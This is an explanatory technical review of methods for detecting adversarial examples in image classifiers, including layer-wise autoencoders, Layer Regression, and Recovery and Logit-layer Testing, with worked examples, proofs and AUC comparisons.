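A classifier's later layers carry less of the pixel detail that makes photographs hard to reconstruct. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) placed autoencoders on these hidden layers and tested two hypotheses. The first, the "adversarial dynamics hypothesis", is that as a perturbation grows, the example moves away from the manifold of clean data more than along it. The second, the "layers dynamics hypothesis", is that this departure is easier to see in the hidden layers than in the pixels.

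The argument for the layers hypothesis uses Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Wójcik and colleagues argue that each layer's constant is greater than 1 in practice, and that the constants of successive layers roughly multiply. Ten layers, each with a constant of 1.5, could then stretch a small change by a factor of about 58.

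In general, though, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is only an upper limit on how much they stretch distances together. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged. Stretching also doesn't help a detector if it affects everything equally. If a layer doubled all distances, the reconstruction errors of clean and adversarial inputs would both quadruple and the AUC would stay the same. Detection becomes easier only if adversarial changes grow more than the normal variation among clean images, in directions in which clean images rarely vary.

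Attacks seem to find directions in which perturbations grow more than average. In *DAFAR*, a detector that rebuilds the image from the classifier's hidden features, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2021) measured how far perturbations moved those features on 1,000 MNIST digits. The average distance was 63 for Gaussian noise, 96 for PGD and 103 for FGSM at the same nominal strength. The attacks moved the features about one and a half times as far as noise did, but noise also moved them a long way, so this distance wouldn't reliably separate an attack from the noise of a bad camera.

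Wójcik and colleagues tested their hypotheses on a ResNet-34 and a 100-layer DenseNet, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They attacked the networks with FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner, and PGD with 100 steps. They kept the classifier's weights fixed and trained a separate autoencoder on the activations at the end of each main block of layers. Each encoder has three convolutional layers and a final layer that outputs a code of 64 numbers, and the decoder mirrors this structure.

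These are Wasserstein autoencoders, whose training includes a penalty that pushes the codes of clean inputs towards a chosen distribution, typically a Gaussian. The latent norm, the L2 length of the code, therefore gives some indication of whether an input lies in an unusual place along the manifold. In the two-output example, the activation (100, 100) has zero reconstruction error, but its code of 100 would stand out if clean codes were mostly between 1 and 3. Each autoencoder thus supplies two features, the reconstruction error and the latent norm.

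A final classifier combines the information from all the autoencoders into a single score. Wójcik and colleagues built it in two ways. In the supervised setting, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary between labelled groups, on examples of the attack it would face. The SVM received the full latent codes instead of the two features. In the unsupervised setting, they trained an Isolation Forest on the two features, using only clean training images. It splits the data at random, one feature at a time, and treats a point as an outlier if a few splits separate it from the rest.

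The table gives AUCs in per cent for three of the six combinations of network and dataset that Wójcik and colleagues tested.

| Network and data | Setting | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | supervised | 100.00 | 99.99 | 91.36 | 97.75 | 99.61 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | unsupervised | 78.38 | 97.51 | 65.31 | 68.15 | 94.20 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | supervised | 99.98 | 99.61 | 86.41 | 95.01 | 97.39 |
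| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | unsupervised | 97.24 | 94.93 | 78.19 | 74.29 | 77.25 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | supervised | 99.98 | 99.75 | 97.26 | 97.80 | 99.43 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | unsupervised | 96.50 | 94.07 | 83.80 | 84.81 | 93.70 |

The supervised results were strong for their time. For Carlini-Wagner on DenseNet and CIFAR-10, the supervised detector reached 97.75%, compared with 87.31% for an earlier detector that fits a Gaussian to each class's activations at every layer. When the detector was trained without adversarial examples, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner were usually the hardest attacks to detect, which is consistent with their small perturbations. On ResNet-34 and CIFAR-10, PGD became easier to detect as the number of steps rose. Wójcik and colleagues don't explain this, but extra steps can push an image further past the decision boundary, which may disturb its activations more.

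Plots of the two features broadly support the layers hypothesis. The clean and adversarial distributions usually differed most in the last layers, but the most informative layer depended on the attack.

### Why labels matter so much

For Carlini-Wagner on DenseNet and CIFAR-10, the AUC falls from 97.75% in the supervised setting to 68.15% in the unsupervised one. The two settings differ in both their features and their training data, but other experiments by Wójcik and colleagues help to separate the causes:

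| Information from each autoencoder | Adversarial examples in training | AUC on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| full latent code | Carlini-Wagner | 97.75% |
| error and norm | Carlini-Wagner | 94.34% |
| full latent code | FGSM only | 92.44% |
| error and norm | none | 68.15% |

Reducing each autoencoder's output to two numbers lowers the score by 3.4 points. Using an Isolation Forest as the final classifier, which is trained without adversarial examples, lowers it by another 26.2 points. Training on examples from a different attack recovers most of this second loss, since an SVM trained only on FGSM scores 92.44% on Carlini-Wagner. The two numbers from each autoencoder evidently contain much of the information needed to detect the attack, but the Isolation Forest doesn't extract it.

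One likely reason is that a one-class method, without labelled examples, can't learn which kinds of unusual input matter. Suppose the errors at an early and a late layer normally rise and fall together, so that clean images score (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3). An adversarial image that scores (1, 2) has two ordinary values in an unusual combination. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that a late error larger than the early one is suspicious. An Isolation Forest splits on one feature at a time and could easily miss it.

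The test set may also widen the gap, because Wójcik and colleagues included images with random noise and counted them as normal. The supervised classifier was trained on such images but the Isolation Forest was not, so the Isolation Forest may have scored harmless noise as more anomalous than a faint attack.

### Reconstruction error against latent norm

To test the adversarial dynamics hypothesis, Wójcik and colleagues trained separate detectors on the reconstruction errors and the latent norms. Across the 30 combinations of network, dataset and attack, the error gave the higher AUC in 22 cases with a supervised classifier and in 27 with an Isolation Forest. For unsupervised detection of Carlini-Wagner attacks on DenseNet with CIFAR-10, the AUC was 70.35% with the error and 59.37% with the norm. Adding the norm to the error lowered the AUC to 68.15%.

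The pattern has exceptions. For PGD on ResNet-34 and CIFAR-100, the unsupervised detector scored 58.00% with the error and 76.67% with the norm. In the supervised test of Carlini-Wagner on DenseNet and CIFAR-10, the norm scored slightly higher than the error, 86.08% against 84.95%. Using both raised the score to 94.34%, so each feature must contain information that the other lacks.

These results show that the error is usually the more useful feature, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis. The latent norm measures only how far a code is from the origin. If an attack moves an activation along the manifold from the truck region to the airplane region, the code can change completely but keep the same length, in which case neither feature would detect the movement. The comparison may therefore underestimate how far attacks move activations along the manifold, and using the full latent codes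 would be a fairer test.

### Later uses of reconstruction error

Gao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection*, combined the image-level and layer-level approaches. They reconstructed the image with a variational autoencoder, which encodes each input as a Gaussian distribution over possible codes instead of a single code, then ran the image and its reconstruction through the classifier and compared the activations. On CIFAR-10, the basic version of their detector had an AUC of 91.76% against attacks computed on the protected classifier. The AUC dropped to 88.94% when the attacker used a different, normally trained network and to 67.25% when the attacker used an adversarially trained one.

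More recent detectors rely less on labelled attacks. The detector in the revised version of *A Few Large Shifts*, by Yun and colleagues, needs only clean images, whereas Wójcik and colleagues needed adversarial examples to get their best results. It also reconstructs intermediate activations from the last hidden layer instead of passing each activation through its own bottleneck, so its reconstruction error measures disagreement between layers.

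Yousefi and Debroy (2026), in *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, apply the method to attacks that alter a network's activations rather than the input pixels. A small device, such as a camera, runs the first layers of the network and sends the activations to a server, which runs the rest. The attacker intercepts the activations and replaces them with altered ones. To make the replacement look natural, the attacker trains a variational autoencoder on intercepted activations, blends the latent code of the real activation with another code, and decodes the result.

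The detector on the server also uses a variational autoencoder, trained only on normal traffic. It measures the reconstruction error and the latent shift, which is how far the code is from where normal codes should be. Interference on a wireless link can raise both. In one test, a simple detector with these two features had a false positive rate of 0.4% on clean transmissions and 30.1% with noise.

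Squaring the differences causes the false alarms. If 100 outputs each have a reconstruction difference of 0.1, the total squared error is 1. If a burst of interference raises one difference to 10, the total becomes about 101, but the median difference stays at 0.1. Yousefi and Debroy therefore add the median and a measure of spread around it, then pass all four features to a one-class SVM, which learns a boundary around normal data. For a strong attack at layer 20 of VGG19 under moderate noise, these additions raised the AUC from 44.3% to 81.5%.

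Depth often had the opposite effect to the one Wójcik and colleagues found. Under severe noise, the improved detector's AUC on VGG19 was 100% at layer 16, 99.4% at layer 18 and 55.5% at layer 20. It also fell between the earliest and deepest layers tested in AlexNet, but in MobileNet it was higher at layer 40 than at layer 20. The two studies measure different things. A pixel attack passes through every earlier layer before reaching a deep one, and its effects can grow on the way. An attacker who edits the activations directly can start at the deep layer and imitate its normal activations.

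## How can one layer's activations be checked against another's?

An autoencoder on a single layer can only detect activations that are unusual for that layer. An attack may produce activations that are ordinary within each layer but unusual in combination, such as truck-like patterns in the early layers followed by airplane-like features at the end. Layer Regression checks for such mismatches by predicting the last hidden layer's activations from those of earlier layers. Recovery Testing (RT), one of the two tests in Yun and colleagues' detector, works backward from the last hidden layer.

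### Predicting the feature vector

Layer Regression adds one small network to the classifier. Mumcu and Yilmaz pick three layers, cut a slice out of each layer's activation and join the slices into a single vector $v(x)$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, then predicts the classifier's feature vector from $v(x)$. Write $a_i(x)$ for the output of layer $i$, where layer $n$ outputs the class probabilities and layer $n-1$ the feature vector. If the feature vector has $D$ numbers and $m$ is the MLP, the detection score is the mean squared error

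$$\ell(x) = \frac{1}{D}\lVert m(v(x)) - a_{n-1}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

Training minimizes the average of the same quantity over clean images, without labels or adversarial examples.

The slices keep the MLP small. On the ResNet-50 classifier they contain at most 5 maps of 28 by 28, 50 maps of 7 by 7 and 10 maps of 14 by 14, or 8,330 numbers in all. The classifier computes these activations anyway, so the detector only has to run the MLP. Mumcu and Yilmaz found that Layer Regression took an average of 0.0004 seconds per image on a desktop computer with an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card. EPS-AD, a detector that perturbs each image many times with a pre-trained diffusion model, took 3.0 seconds. Mumcu and Yilmaz describe Layer Regression as 1.3 million times faster, but these two timings imply a factor of about 7,500.

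*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2024), an earlier preprint, sets the detection threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores on the training images. An MLP usually fits its training images better than new ones, so this threshold is likely to be too low and to flag more clean images than intended. Setting the threshold on a separate batch of clean images avoids this problem.

### Does an adversarial change have to grow?

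Mumcu and Yilmaz base the method on a conjecture about where attacks have their effect. For any network with more than one layer, they expect that

$$\lVert a_1(x') - a_1(x) \rVert_\infty < \lVert a_n(x') - a_n(x) \rVert_\infty.$$

They reason that an attack pushes the output as far as possible from its clean value, while the small perturbation budget should keep the first layer's activations close to normal.

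The 2024 preprint presented this inequality as a theorem, but its proof ends by asserting that a perturbation aligned with the network's weights grows as it passes through the layers, which is nearly the same as the claim being proved. The published version rightly calls the inequality a conjecture.

The inequality also compares quantities on different scales. A probability can change by at most 1, but the first layer's outputs have no such limit. In a plain ReLU network, multiplying the first layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 leaves the predictions unchanged, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output equally. If an attack originally changed the first layer by 0.01 and the probabilities by 0.9, it would now change the first layer by 10 while still changing the probabilities by 0.9, so the conjecture would be false.

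L2 distances, which the practical detector uses, are also hard to compare between layers of different dimension. The first layer of ResNet-110 outputs 16,384 numbers and its last hidden layer outputs 64. Suppose an attack changes every number by 0.01 in the first layer and by 0.1 in the last hidden layer. The L2 distances are 1.28 and 0.8, so the first layer seems to change more, although each of its numbers changes only a tenth as much. The L-infinity norm avoids this because it takes only the largest change, but it is still sensitive to scale.

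For their experimental check, Mumcu and Yilmaz used a relative measure that avoids both problems:

$$\tilde{d}_i = \frac{\lVert a_i(x') - a_i(x) \rVert_2}{\lVert a_i(x') \rVert_2 + \lVert a_i(x) \rVert_2}.$$

This ratio lies between 0 and 1, and multiplying a layer's outputs by a constant doesn't change it. For PGD attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, the ratio was larger for the feature vector than for the first layer. This supports a conjecture about relative change, but only for one network and one attack. The comparison doesn't show whether harmless noise grows in the same way. The ratio can also understate the disturbance in a layer whose outputs are large but nearly the same for every image, because the constant part inflates the denominator.

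Even if the conjecture held everywhere, it would not guarantee detection, because detection depends on how far the feature vector moves compared with the MLP's errors. Suppose the MLP's prediction for a clean image is a distance of 1 from the true feature vector, and an attack moves the feature vector by 4 and the prediction by 0.5. The new distance is at least 4 − 0.5 − 1 = 2.5, so the error must rise. If the feature vector moves by only 1 and the prediction still moves by 0.5, the new distance could be anything from 0 to 2.5, so the error could fall even if the first layer barely changed.

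The MLP must also not copy the classifier too closely, because a perfect copy of the classifier's own layers would have no error even on adversarial images. Layer Regression needs a predictor that matches the classifier on clean images but isn't as sensitive to adversarial perturbations. Mumcu and Yilmaz assume this when they require the predictor to be stable, meaning that a small change in its input causes only a small change in its output. A small MLP that receives only slices of the activations may well be stable, but training on clean images doesn't ensure it.

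### Which layers should the prediction start from?

Choosing the input layers involves a trade-off. An attack barely changes the earliest activations, but they are many layers away from the feature vector, so it is hard to predict accurately from them. The feature vector is easy to predict from late activations, but the attack has already changed those too, so the prediction changes along with the feature vector.

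Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the trade-off on CIFAR-100 with DeiT, a vision transformer that divides an image into patches and uses attention layers to combine information across them. The table gives AUCs in per cent for PGD and for PIF, an iterative gradient-based attack that spreads its changes over patches of pixels.

| Input to the MLP | PGD | PIF |
|---|---|---|
| first attention layer | 69.7 | 74.4 |
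| layers 5, 6 and 7 | 86.7 | 97.2 |
| layers 8, 13 and 17 | 75.1 | 74.6 |
| last attention layer | 56.7 | 52.1 |

The last attention layer is hardly better than guessing, as the trade-off predicts, and a group of fairly early layers works best.

This experiment also qualifies the claim that the detector needs only clean data. The scores for layers 5, 6 and 7 are identical to DeiT's PGD and PIF scores in the main CIFAR-100 results, so Mumcu and Yilmaz seem to have chosen these layers by looking at the attacks on which they then report success. The MLP still trains only on clean images, but a defender without adversarial examples could easily have picked layers 8, 13 and 17, which Mumcu and Yilmaz use for DeiT on ImageNet. With those layers, the AUC for PGD would have been 75.1%.

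The best depth probably varies between networks. For ResNet-50, the MLP receives the 5th, 8th and 13th of 15 convolutional layers. The 13th is late enough to fall outside the middle three-fifths of the network, from which the method's own selection procedure draws layers at random. The detector still does well on ResNet-50.

### Results on convolutional networks and transformers

The main test covers three convolutional networks and three transformers, each on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Mumcu and Yilmaz attacked them with BIM, PGD, APGD, PIF, VMI, VNI and ANDA. All seven use gradients and an L-infinity budget, and the last four aim to produce perturbations that also fool other networks. The attacker knows the classifier but not the detector. The average AUC over all 84 combinations was about 98%. The 2024 preprint gives averages for each network to three decimal places, which makes it possible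 to separate the two architectures:

| Classifier | Type | ImageNet AUC (%) | CIFAR-100 AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | convolutional | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 97.4 | 97.9 |
| InceptionV3 | convolutional | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| **Average** | **convolutional** | **97.7** | **99.2** |
| ViT | transformer | 99.0 | 95.2 |
| DeiT | transformer | 99.6 | 92.5 |
| LeViT | transformer | 98.1 | 97.0 |
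| **Average** | **transformer** | **98.9** | **94.9** |

The transformers score slightly higher on ImageNet, while the convolutional networks score about four points higher on CIFAR-100. The lowest result is 92.0% for the convolutional networks (InceptionV3 on ImageNet) and 84.6% for the transformers (ViT on CIFAR-100). Both are for ANDA, which was also the hardest attack on average.

All seven attacks keep raising the loss within a fixed budget, which tends to push the feature vector far from its clean value. The main test includes neither Carlini-Wagner nor Square Attack, which stop at or just past the decision boundary. Mumcu and Yilmaz did test AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, and report AUCs between 96% and 99% for the six ImageNet classifiers, each within a point of the AUC for APGD. But APGD is the first attack in AutoAttack and usually fools an undefended network, so it probably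 produced most of these images too. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well the method detects attacks that stop near the boundary.

The detector also performed well in several other settings. On ResNet-50 and ViT, its AUC was 98% or 99% for targeted versions of PGD and APGD, and 95% or 96% for L2 versions. For PGD on ViT, the AUC was the same at every budget from 4/255 to 128/255, although the 2024 preprint reports a small drop at the smaller budget of 0.01 (under 3/255). With a ResNet-50 trained on traffic signs, the AUC was 95% for adversarial patches and 94% for an attack that imitates natural light. Mumcu and Yilmaz also tested the method on video and speech, where its AUC averaged 93% on two video classifiers and 99% on a speech recognizer.

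The comparison with other defences needs some care because most of the six fast alternatives, the best of which had an average AUC of 64%, are methods for removing perturbations. Mumcu and Yilmaz turned these into detectors by checking whether the predicted class changed after the clean-up. Feature squeezing, which simplifies an image and measures how much the prediction changes, had AUCs of only 1% or 2% for most attacks on VGG19 with CIFAR-100. An AUC that low means the detector separates clean and adversarial images almost perfectly but ranks them the wrong way round. The predictions for adversarial images must have changed less than those for clean ones, probably because the attacks had pushed the images deep into the wrong class. EPS-AD did much better. In a smaller test with 1,000 images and three classifiers, it matched Layer Regression's average AUC of 99%, but Layer Regression was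 faster.

The evaluation also excludes clean images that the classifier gets wrong, which leaves 4,257 of the 10,000 ImageNet test images for VGG19 and 8,457 for ViT. Misclassified clean images may well have unusual combinations of activations, and a deployed detector would have to handle them. Mumcu and Yilmaz report only AUCs, so the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1% is unknown.

### Reconstructing earlier layers

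RT reverses the direction of prediction. Yun and colleagues call the activation of layer $k$ $z_k(x)$ and that of the last hidden layer $z_L(x)$. For each layer they train a separate MLP $R_k$, called a recovery module, to reconstruct $z_k$ from $z_L$. The reconstruction error at layer $k$ is

$$e_k(x) = \lVert z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x)) \rVert_2^2,$$

and the training loss adds these errors across layers and averages them over $N$ clean images:

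$$\mathcal{L}_{RT} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=k_{RT}}^{L-1} \lVert z_k(x_j) - R_k(z_L(x_j)) \rVert_2^2.$$

The number $k_{RT}$ sets the earliest layer that RT reconstructs. In the revised paper, Yun and colleagues divide ResNet-110 into 56 feature blocks, so RT can reconstruct up to 55 activations, all from the same 64 numbers.

Those 64 numbers can't contain everything in the earlier activations. Photographs of a red truck and a blue truck produce different early activations, but their final features may be nearly the same. Training on squared error pushes each recovery module towards outputting the average activation of all clean images that share a given $z_L$. Clean images therefore always have some reconstruction error, and an attack is detectable only if it adds noticeably to that error.

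An attack can create a mismatch between a layer's activations and their reconstruction in at least two ways. Given a photograph of a truck, it may produce airplane features in the last hidden layer while the early layers still respond mainly to the truck. The recovery modules then reconstruct airplane-like early activations, which don't match the real ones. Or the attack may disturb a middle layer in a way that barely affects $z_L$, so the reconstruction changes little while the layer's activation moves away from it.

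Very early layers may contribute more noise than useful information, which is a reason to set $k_{RT}$ above 1. In an ablation from the revised version, Yun and colleagues started RT and their logit test at the same layer. Compared with the best separate starting layers, the combined detector's AUC for PGD was 3.45 points lower when both tests started at layer 1 and 1.33 points lower when both started at layer 30. Because the ablation changes both tests at once, it doesn't isolate the effect on RT. Finding the best starting layers also requires attack results, as does choosing layers by AUC for Layer Regression.

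### When must the reconstruction error rise?

Theorem 1 in the revised version of *A Few Large Shifts* concerns a sufficient condition for an attack to raise the error at a layer. Such a condition follows from the triangle inequality, which says that a direct path is never longer than a detour. Let $r_k(x) = \lVert z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x)) \rVert_2$ be the unsquared error. The error rises if

$$\lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x) \rVert_2 > \lVert R_k(z_L(x')) - R_k(z_L(x)) \rVert_2 + 2r_k(x).$$

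In words, the attack must move the activation further than it moves the reconstruction, by more than twice the clean error. To prove this, take a detour from the clean activation $z_k(x)$ to the altered activation $z_k(x')$:

1. Go from the clean activation to its reconstruction, a distance of $r_k(x)$.
2. Go from the clean reconstruction to the altered one, a distance of $\lVert R_k(z_L(x')) - R_k(z_L(x)) \rVert_2$.
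3. Go from the altered reconstruction to the altered activation, a distance of $r_k(x')$.

The direct path is no longer than these three steps together, so

$$r_k(x') \geq \lVert z_k(x') - z_k(x) \rVert_2 - \lVert R_k(z_L(x')) - R_k(z_L(x)) \rVert_2 - r_k(x).$$

Under the condition, the right-hand side is greater than $r_k(x)$. Squaring both sides gives $e_k(x') > e_k(x)$.

The condition often fails when an attack's effect grows as it moves through the network. Suppose a toy classifier has one number at layer $k$ and one at the last hidden layer. Clean trucks produce 1 at both layers and clean airplanes produce 5 at both, so the recovery module copies the later number. An attack on a truck changes the earlier number from 1 to 1.2 and the later one from 1 to 5. The activation moves by 0.2 and its reconstruction by 4, so the condition isn't met. The error still rises from 0 to 3.8, because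 the reconstruction is now that of an airplane.

By a similar argument, the error must also rise if the reconstruction moves more than $2r_k(x)$ further than the activation. RT therefore works whenever the two distances differ enough, whichever is larger. It can miss an attack that moves both by the same amount in the same direction. If the attack in the example had also raised the earlier number to 5, the error would have stayed at zero, since the image would look like a clean airplane at both layers.

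The preprint's version of Theorem 1 adds assumptions that exclude this second route to detection. It requires every clean error to be at most a small $\varepsilon$ and every recovery module to be nearly flat, so that a change in $z_L$ moves the reconstruction by at most a small factor $\alpha$ times as much. These two requirements pull against each other. For any two clean images $x$ and $y$, the triangle inequality gives

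$$\lVert z_k(x) - z_k(y) \rVert_2 \leq 2\varepsilon + \alpha \lVert z_L(x) - z_L(y) \rVert_2.$$

Suppose images of a truck and an airplane are 10 apart at layer $k$ and 5 apart at the last hidden layer. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, then $\alpha$ must be at least 1.6, because a flatter module could not reconstruct both images that accurately. So the flatness assumption is realistic only for layers where the distances between clean images are small compared with their distances at the last hidden layer.

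The preprint also assumes that an attack's typical shift at layer $k$ is large enough to meet the condition and that much smaller shifts are rare, and it concludes that the error rises with high probability. This comes close to assuming the result, because we want to know whether attacks shift a layer that far.

A higher error doesn't guarantee detection either. The theorem compares an adversarial image with its own clean original, whereas a detector compares it with clean images in general. If an attack raises an error from 1 to 2 and many clean images have errors of 3, a threshold on that error can't catch the attack without also flagging those clean images. The theorem is also limited to the error at a single layer, whereas RT combines the errors from all layers in a more complicated way.

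### From errors to a score

RT is meant to give high scores to images whose errors are both large and concentrated in a few layers. With $n$ recovered layers and $e = (e_1, \ldots, e_n)$ for their errors, the score is

$$RT(x) = \left(\log n - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\right) \cdot \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_k\right).$$

The softmax turns the errors into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, just as it turns logits into probabilities. The entropy of those shares, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, is $\log n$ when all the shares are equal and 0 when one layer's share is 1. The first factor, the concentration term, therefore runs from 0 for equal errors to $\log n$ when one error dominates. The second factor measures the overall size of the errors.

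The preprint uses $\log(L-1)$ instead of $\log n$. The two are equal only if RT reconstructs every layer before the last. Otherwise, the concentration term is above zero even when all the errors are equal.

In an example with four recovered layers, a clean image has errors of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, and an adversarial image has errors of 1.0, 1.2, 6.0 and 1.5. The clean image's mean error is 1, whose logarithm is 0, so its score is 0. For the adversarial image, the softmax gives the third layer 97.5% of the total. The concentration term is 1.24 and the logarithm of the mean error is 0.886, which gives a score of about 1.10, so RT correctly ranks the adversarial image above the clean one.

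Now divide every error by ten. This is what would happen if all the activations were about 3.2 times smaller and the recovery modules adjusted accordingly, since the errors are squared distances. The pattern across layers is the same, but the scores change:

| Image | Errors | Concentration term | Log of mean error | RT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | original | 0.0025 | 0 | 0 |
| adversarial | original | 1.24 | 0.886 | 1.10 |
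| clean | divided by 10 | 0.000025 | −2.30 | −0.00006 |
| adversarial | divided by 10 | 0.025 | −1.42 | −0.035 |
| clean | multiplied by 10 | 0.22 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| adversarial | multiplied by 10 | 1.39 | 3.19 | 4.42 |

With the smaller errors, the adversarial image scores below the clean one, because the logarithm of a mean error below 1 is negative and a more concentrated pattern then lowers the score. The softmax also depends on scale, because it responds to the differences between errors, not their ratios. Dividing the errors by ten makes the four shares almost equal. Multiplying them by ten concentrates the shares, so that even the clean image has more than half of its total on one layer.

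The score can also miss an attack that raises all the errors equally. If every layer had an error of 6, the concentration term would be 0, and so would the score.

Layer Regression isn't sensitive to scale in this way, because shrinking all its errors by the same factor doesn't change how it ranks the images. RT could become less sensitive by dividing each layer's error by that layer's average error on clean images. Typical clean errors would then be near 1, and layers with naturally large errors would no longer dominate the softmax. The preprint calls $e_k$ a "normalized squared error", but its formula contains no normalization. An activation with more values therefore tends to have a larger error, even if RT reconstructs each value equally well.

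RT often works well without such a correction. Its AUC averages 96.42% over five attacks on ResNet-110 in the revised version, presumably because the errors in that network are on a scale that suits the formula. The combined RLT score also squares RT after normalizing it, so an unusually low RT score can count as suspicious, just as a high one can. The raw RT score may still rank images incorrectly on another classifier.

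### Which part of the score does the work?

In the revised version, Yun and colleagues removed each factor in turn and measured the AUC on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the full score.

| Attack | Without the log of the mean error | Without the concentration term |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | −19.59 | −0.95 |
| PGD | +0.20 | −2.54 |
| Carlini-Wagner | −10.95 | −0.81 |
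| AutoAttack | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Square Attack | −19.70 | −0.86 |
| **Average** | **−10.02** | **−1.04** |

Removing the error term lowers the average AUC about ten times as much as removing the concentration term. Without the concentration term, the score is just the logarithm of the mean reconstruction error, which ranks images in the same order as the mean itself. This much simpler detector still has an average AUC of 95.38%. It also never reverses its ranking when the errors shrink, and it would detect an attack that raises all the errors equally.

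The concentration term helps most against PGD, where it adds 2.54 points. Against PGD and AutoAttack, it performs about the same with or without the error term. But the concentration term also depends on the size of the errors. Larger errors usually differ more from each other, and the softmax turns these differences into more unequal shares. In the four-layer example, multiplying the clean errors by ten raised the concentration term from 0.0025 to 0.22 without changing how the total error was divided among the layers. The good results against PGD and AutoAttack could therefore be partly due to error size. A cleaner ablation would divide each error by the sum of all the errors before computing the entropy, so that only their relative sizes could affect the result.

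## How can the logits be tested when no later layer follows them?

RT checks each hidden layer against the last hidden layer, $z_L$, which comes after it. The logits come after $z_L$, so RT has no later activation from which to reconstruct them. Predicting them forward from $z_L$ wouldn't help, because the classifier's final layer computes them as a linear function,

$$\ell(x) = A z_L(x) + b.$$

A module trained on clean images could learn $A$ and $b$. It would then predict the logits of every input perfectly, including adversarial ones.

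An attack can change the answer while barely changing the hidden layers. Suppose the truck logit leads the airplane logit by 1, and the two classes' rows in $A$ differ by a vector of length 5. Moving $z_L$ by slightly more than 0.2 in the right direction then changes the answer to "airplane". If $z_L$ has length 10, the move is only about 2% of that length, and the recovery modules may reconstruct nearly the same earlier activations as they did before the move.

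Logit-layer Testing (LT) tests for instability by altering the image slightly and comparing the effect on the prediction with the effect on the hidden layers. If an attack has pushed an image just across a decision boundary, a small further change may push it back.

### From a slight alteration to a score

Yun and colleagues define LT in the revised version of their paper (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026) using the softmax probabilities $p(x)$ for an image $x$ and $G$ learned transformations $W^{(g)}$. For each transformation, LT runs the altered image $W^{(g)}x$ through the classifier and computes two quantities.

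The feature change is the average squared distance between the activations for the two images, from a chosen layer $k_{LT}$ to the last hidden layer:

$$\Delta z^{(g)} = \frac{1}{L-k_{LT}+1}\sum_{i=k_{LT}}^{L}\lVert z_i(x) - z_i(W^{(g)}x)\rVert_2^2.$$

The prediction deviation compares the original answer with the new probabilities:

$$\Delta p^{(g)} = \lVert o_{\hat{y}} - p(W^{(g)}x)\rVert_2^2.$$

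Here $o_{\hat{y}}$ is a list with a 1 for the class predicted for the original image and a 0 for every other class. The deviation is 0 if the classifier assigns probability 1 to the same class after the transformation, and 2 if it assigns probability 1 to a different class.

LT multiplies the deviation by the entropy $H$ of the original probabilities, which is close to zero for a confident prediction and larger for an uncertain one. It then divides by the feature change, takes the logarithm and averages over the transformations:

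$$LT(x) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left[\log\left(H(p(x))\,\Delta p^{(g)} + \delta\right) - \log\left(\Delta z^{(g)} + \delta\right)\right].$$

The tiny constant $\delta$ keeps the logarithms finite. Dividing by the feature change adjusts for transformations that alter an image a lot, which can reasonably alter the prediction too. The logarithm limits the influence of any single transformation. If four transformations gave ratios of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.1, their ordinary average would be 0.026, but averaging their logarithms would correspond to a ratio of 0.003.

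The deviation reflects the classifier's uncertainty as well as the change caused by the transformation. If the classifier gives "truck" 70% and "airplane" 30%, the deviation is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 even when the transformation has no effect. An uncertain prediction therefore raises LT twice, through the entropy and through the deviation. The feature change, like RT's errors, gives more weight to large layers. In ResNet-110, the same change per number counts 256 times as much in the first blocks as in the last hidden layer.

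### Learning what counts as a slight alteration

The detector learns its transformations from clean images while the classifier's weights stay fixed. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues call these transformations learned masks in *A Few Large Shifts (AFLS) Assumption-based Adversarial Examples (AEs) Detection*, the guide to their published code, and use four by default. The papers call them matrices, but they can't be full matrices. A full matrix for a CIFAR image would have 3,072 × 3,072, or about 9.4 million, weights, while the preprint lists only 2.59 million parameters for the whole detector. A mask that rescales each colour value, for example from 0.50 to 0.49, needs only 3,072 weights.

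In one experiment in the revised paper, Yun and colleagues fit both the transformations and RT's recovery modules on 40,000 clean training images. Because training includes no attacks, it can keep the feature change small for clean images but can't make it large for adversarial ones. The transformation must also change the image somewhat, because otherwise the feature change would always be zero and LT would rank images only by the classifier's uncertainty.

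### When does an attack raise the score?

The preprint gives two theorems about LT for an attack that changes the label but keeps the hidden features close to those of the clean image, so that RT's errors stay low. Both theorems assume that a transformation shifts the hidden features of the adversarial image about as much as those of the clean image.

According to Theorem 2, the transformation will change the predicted class. The proof is that the image must be near a decision boundary, so even a mild transformation can carry it across. But this shows only that the class can change, because a transformation could also move the image further from the boundary.

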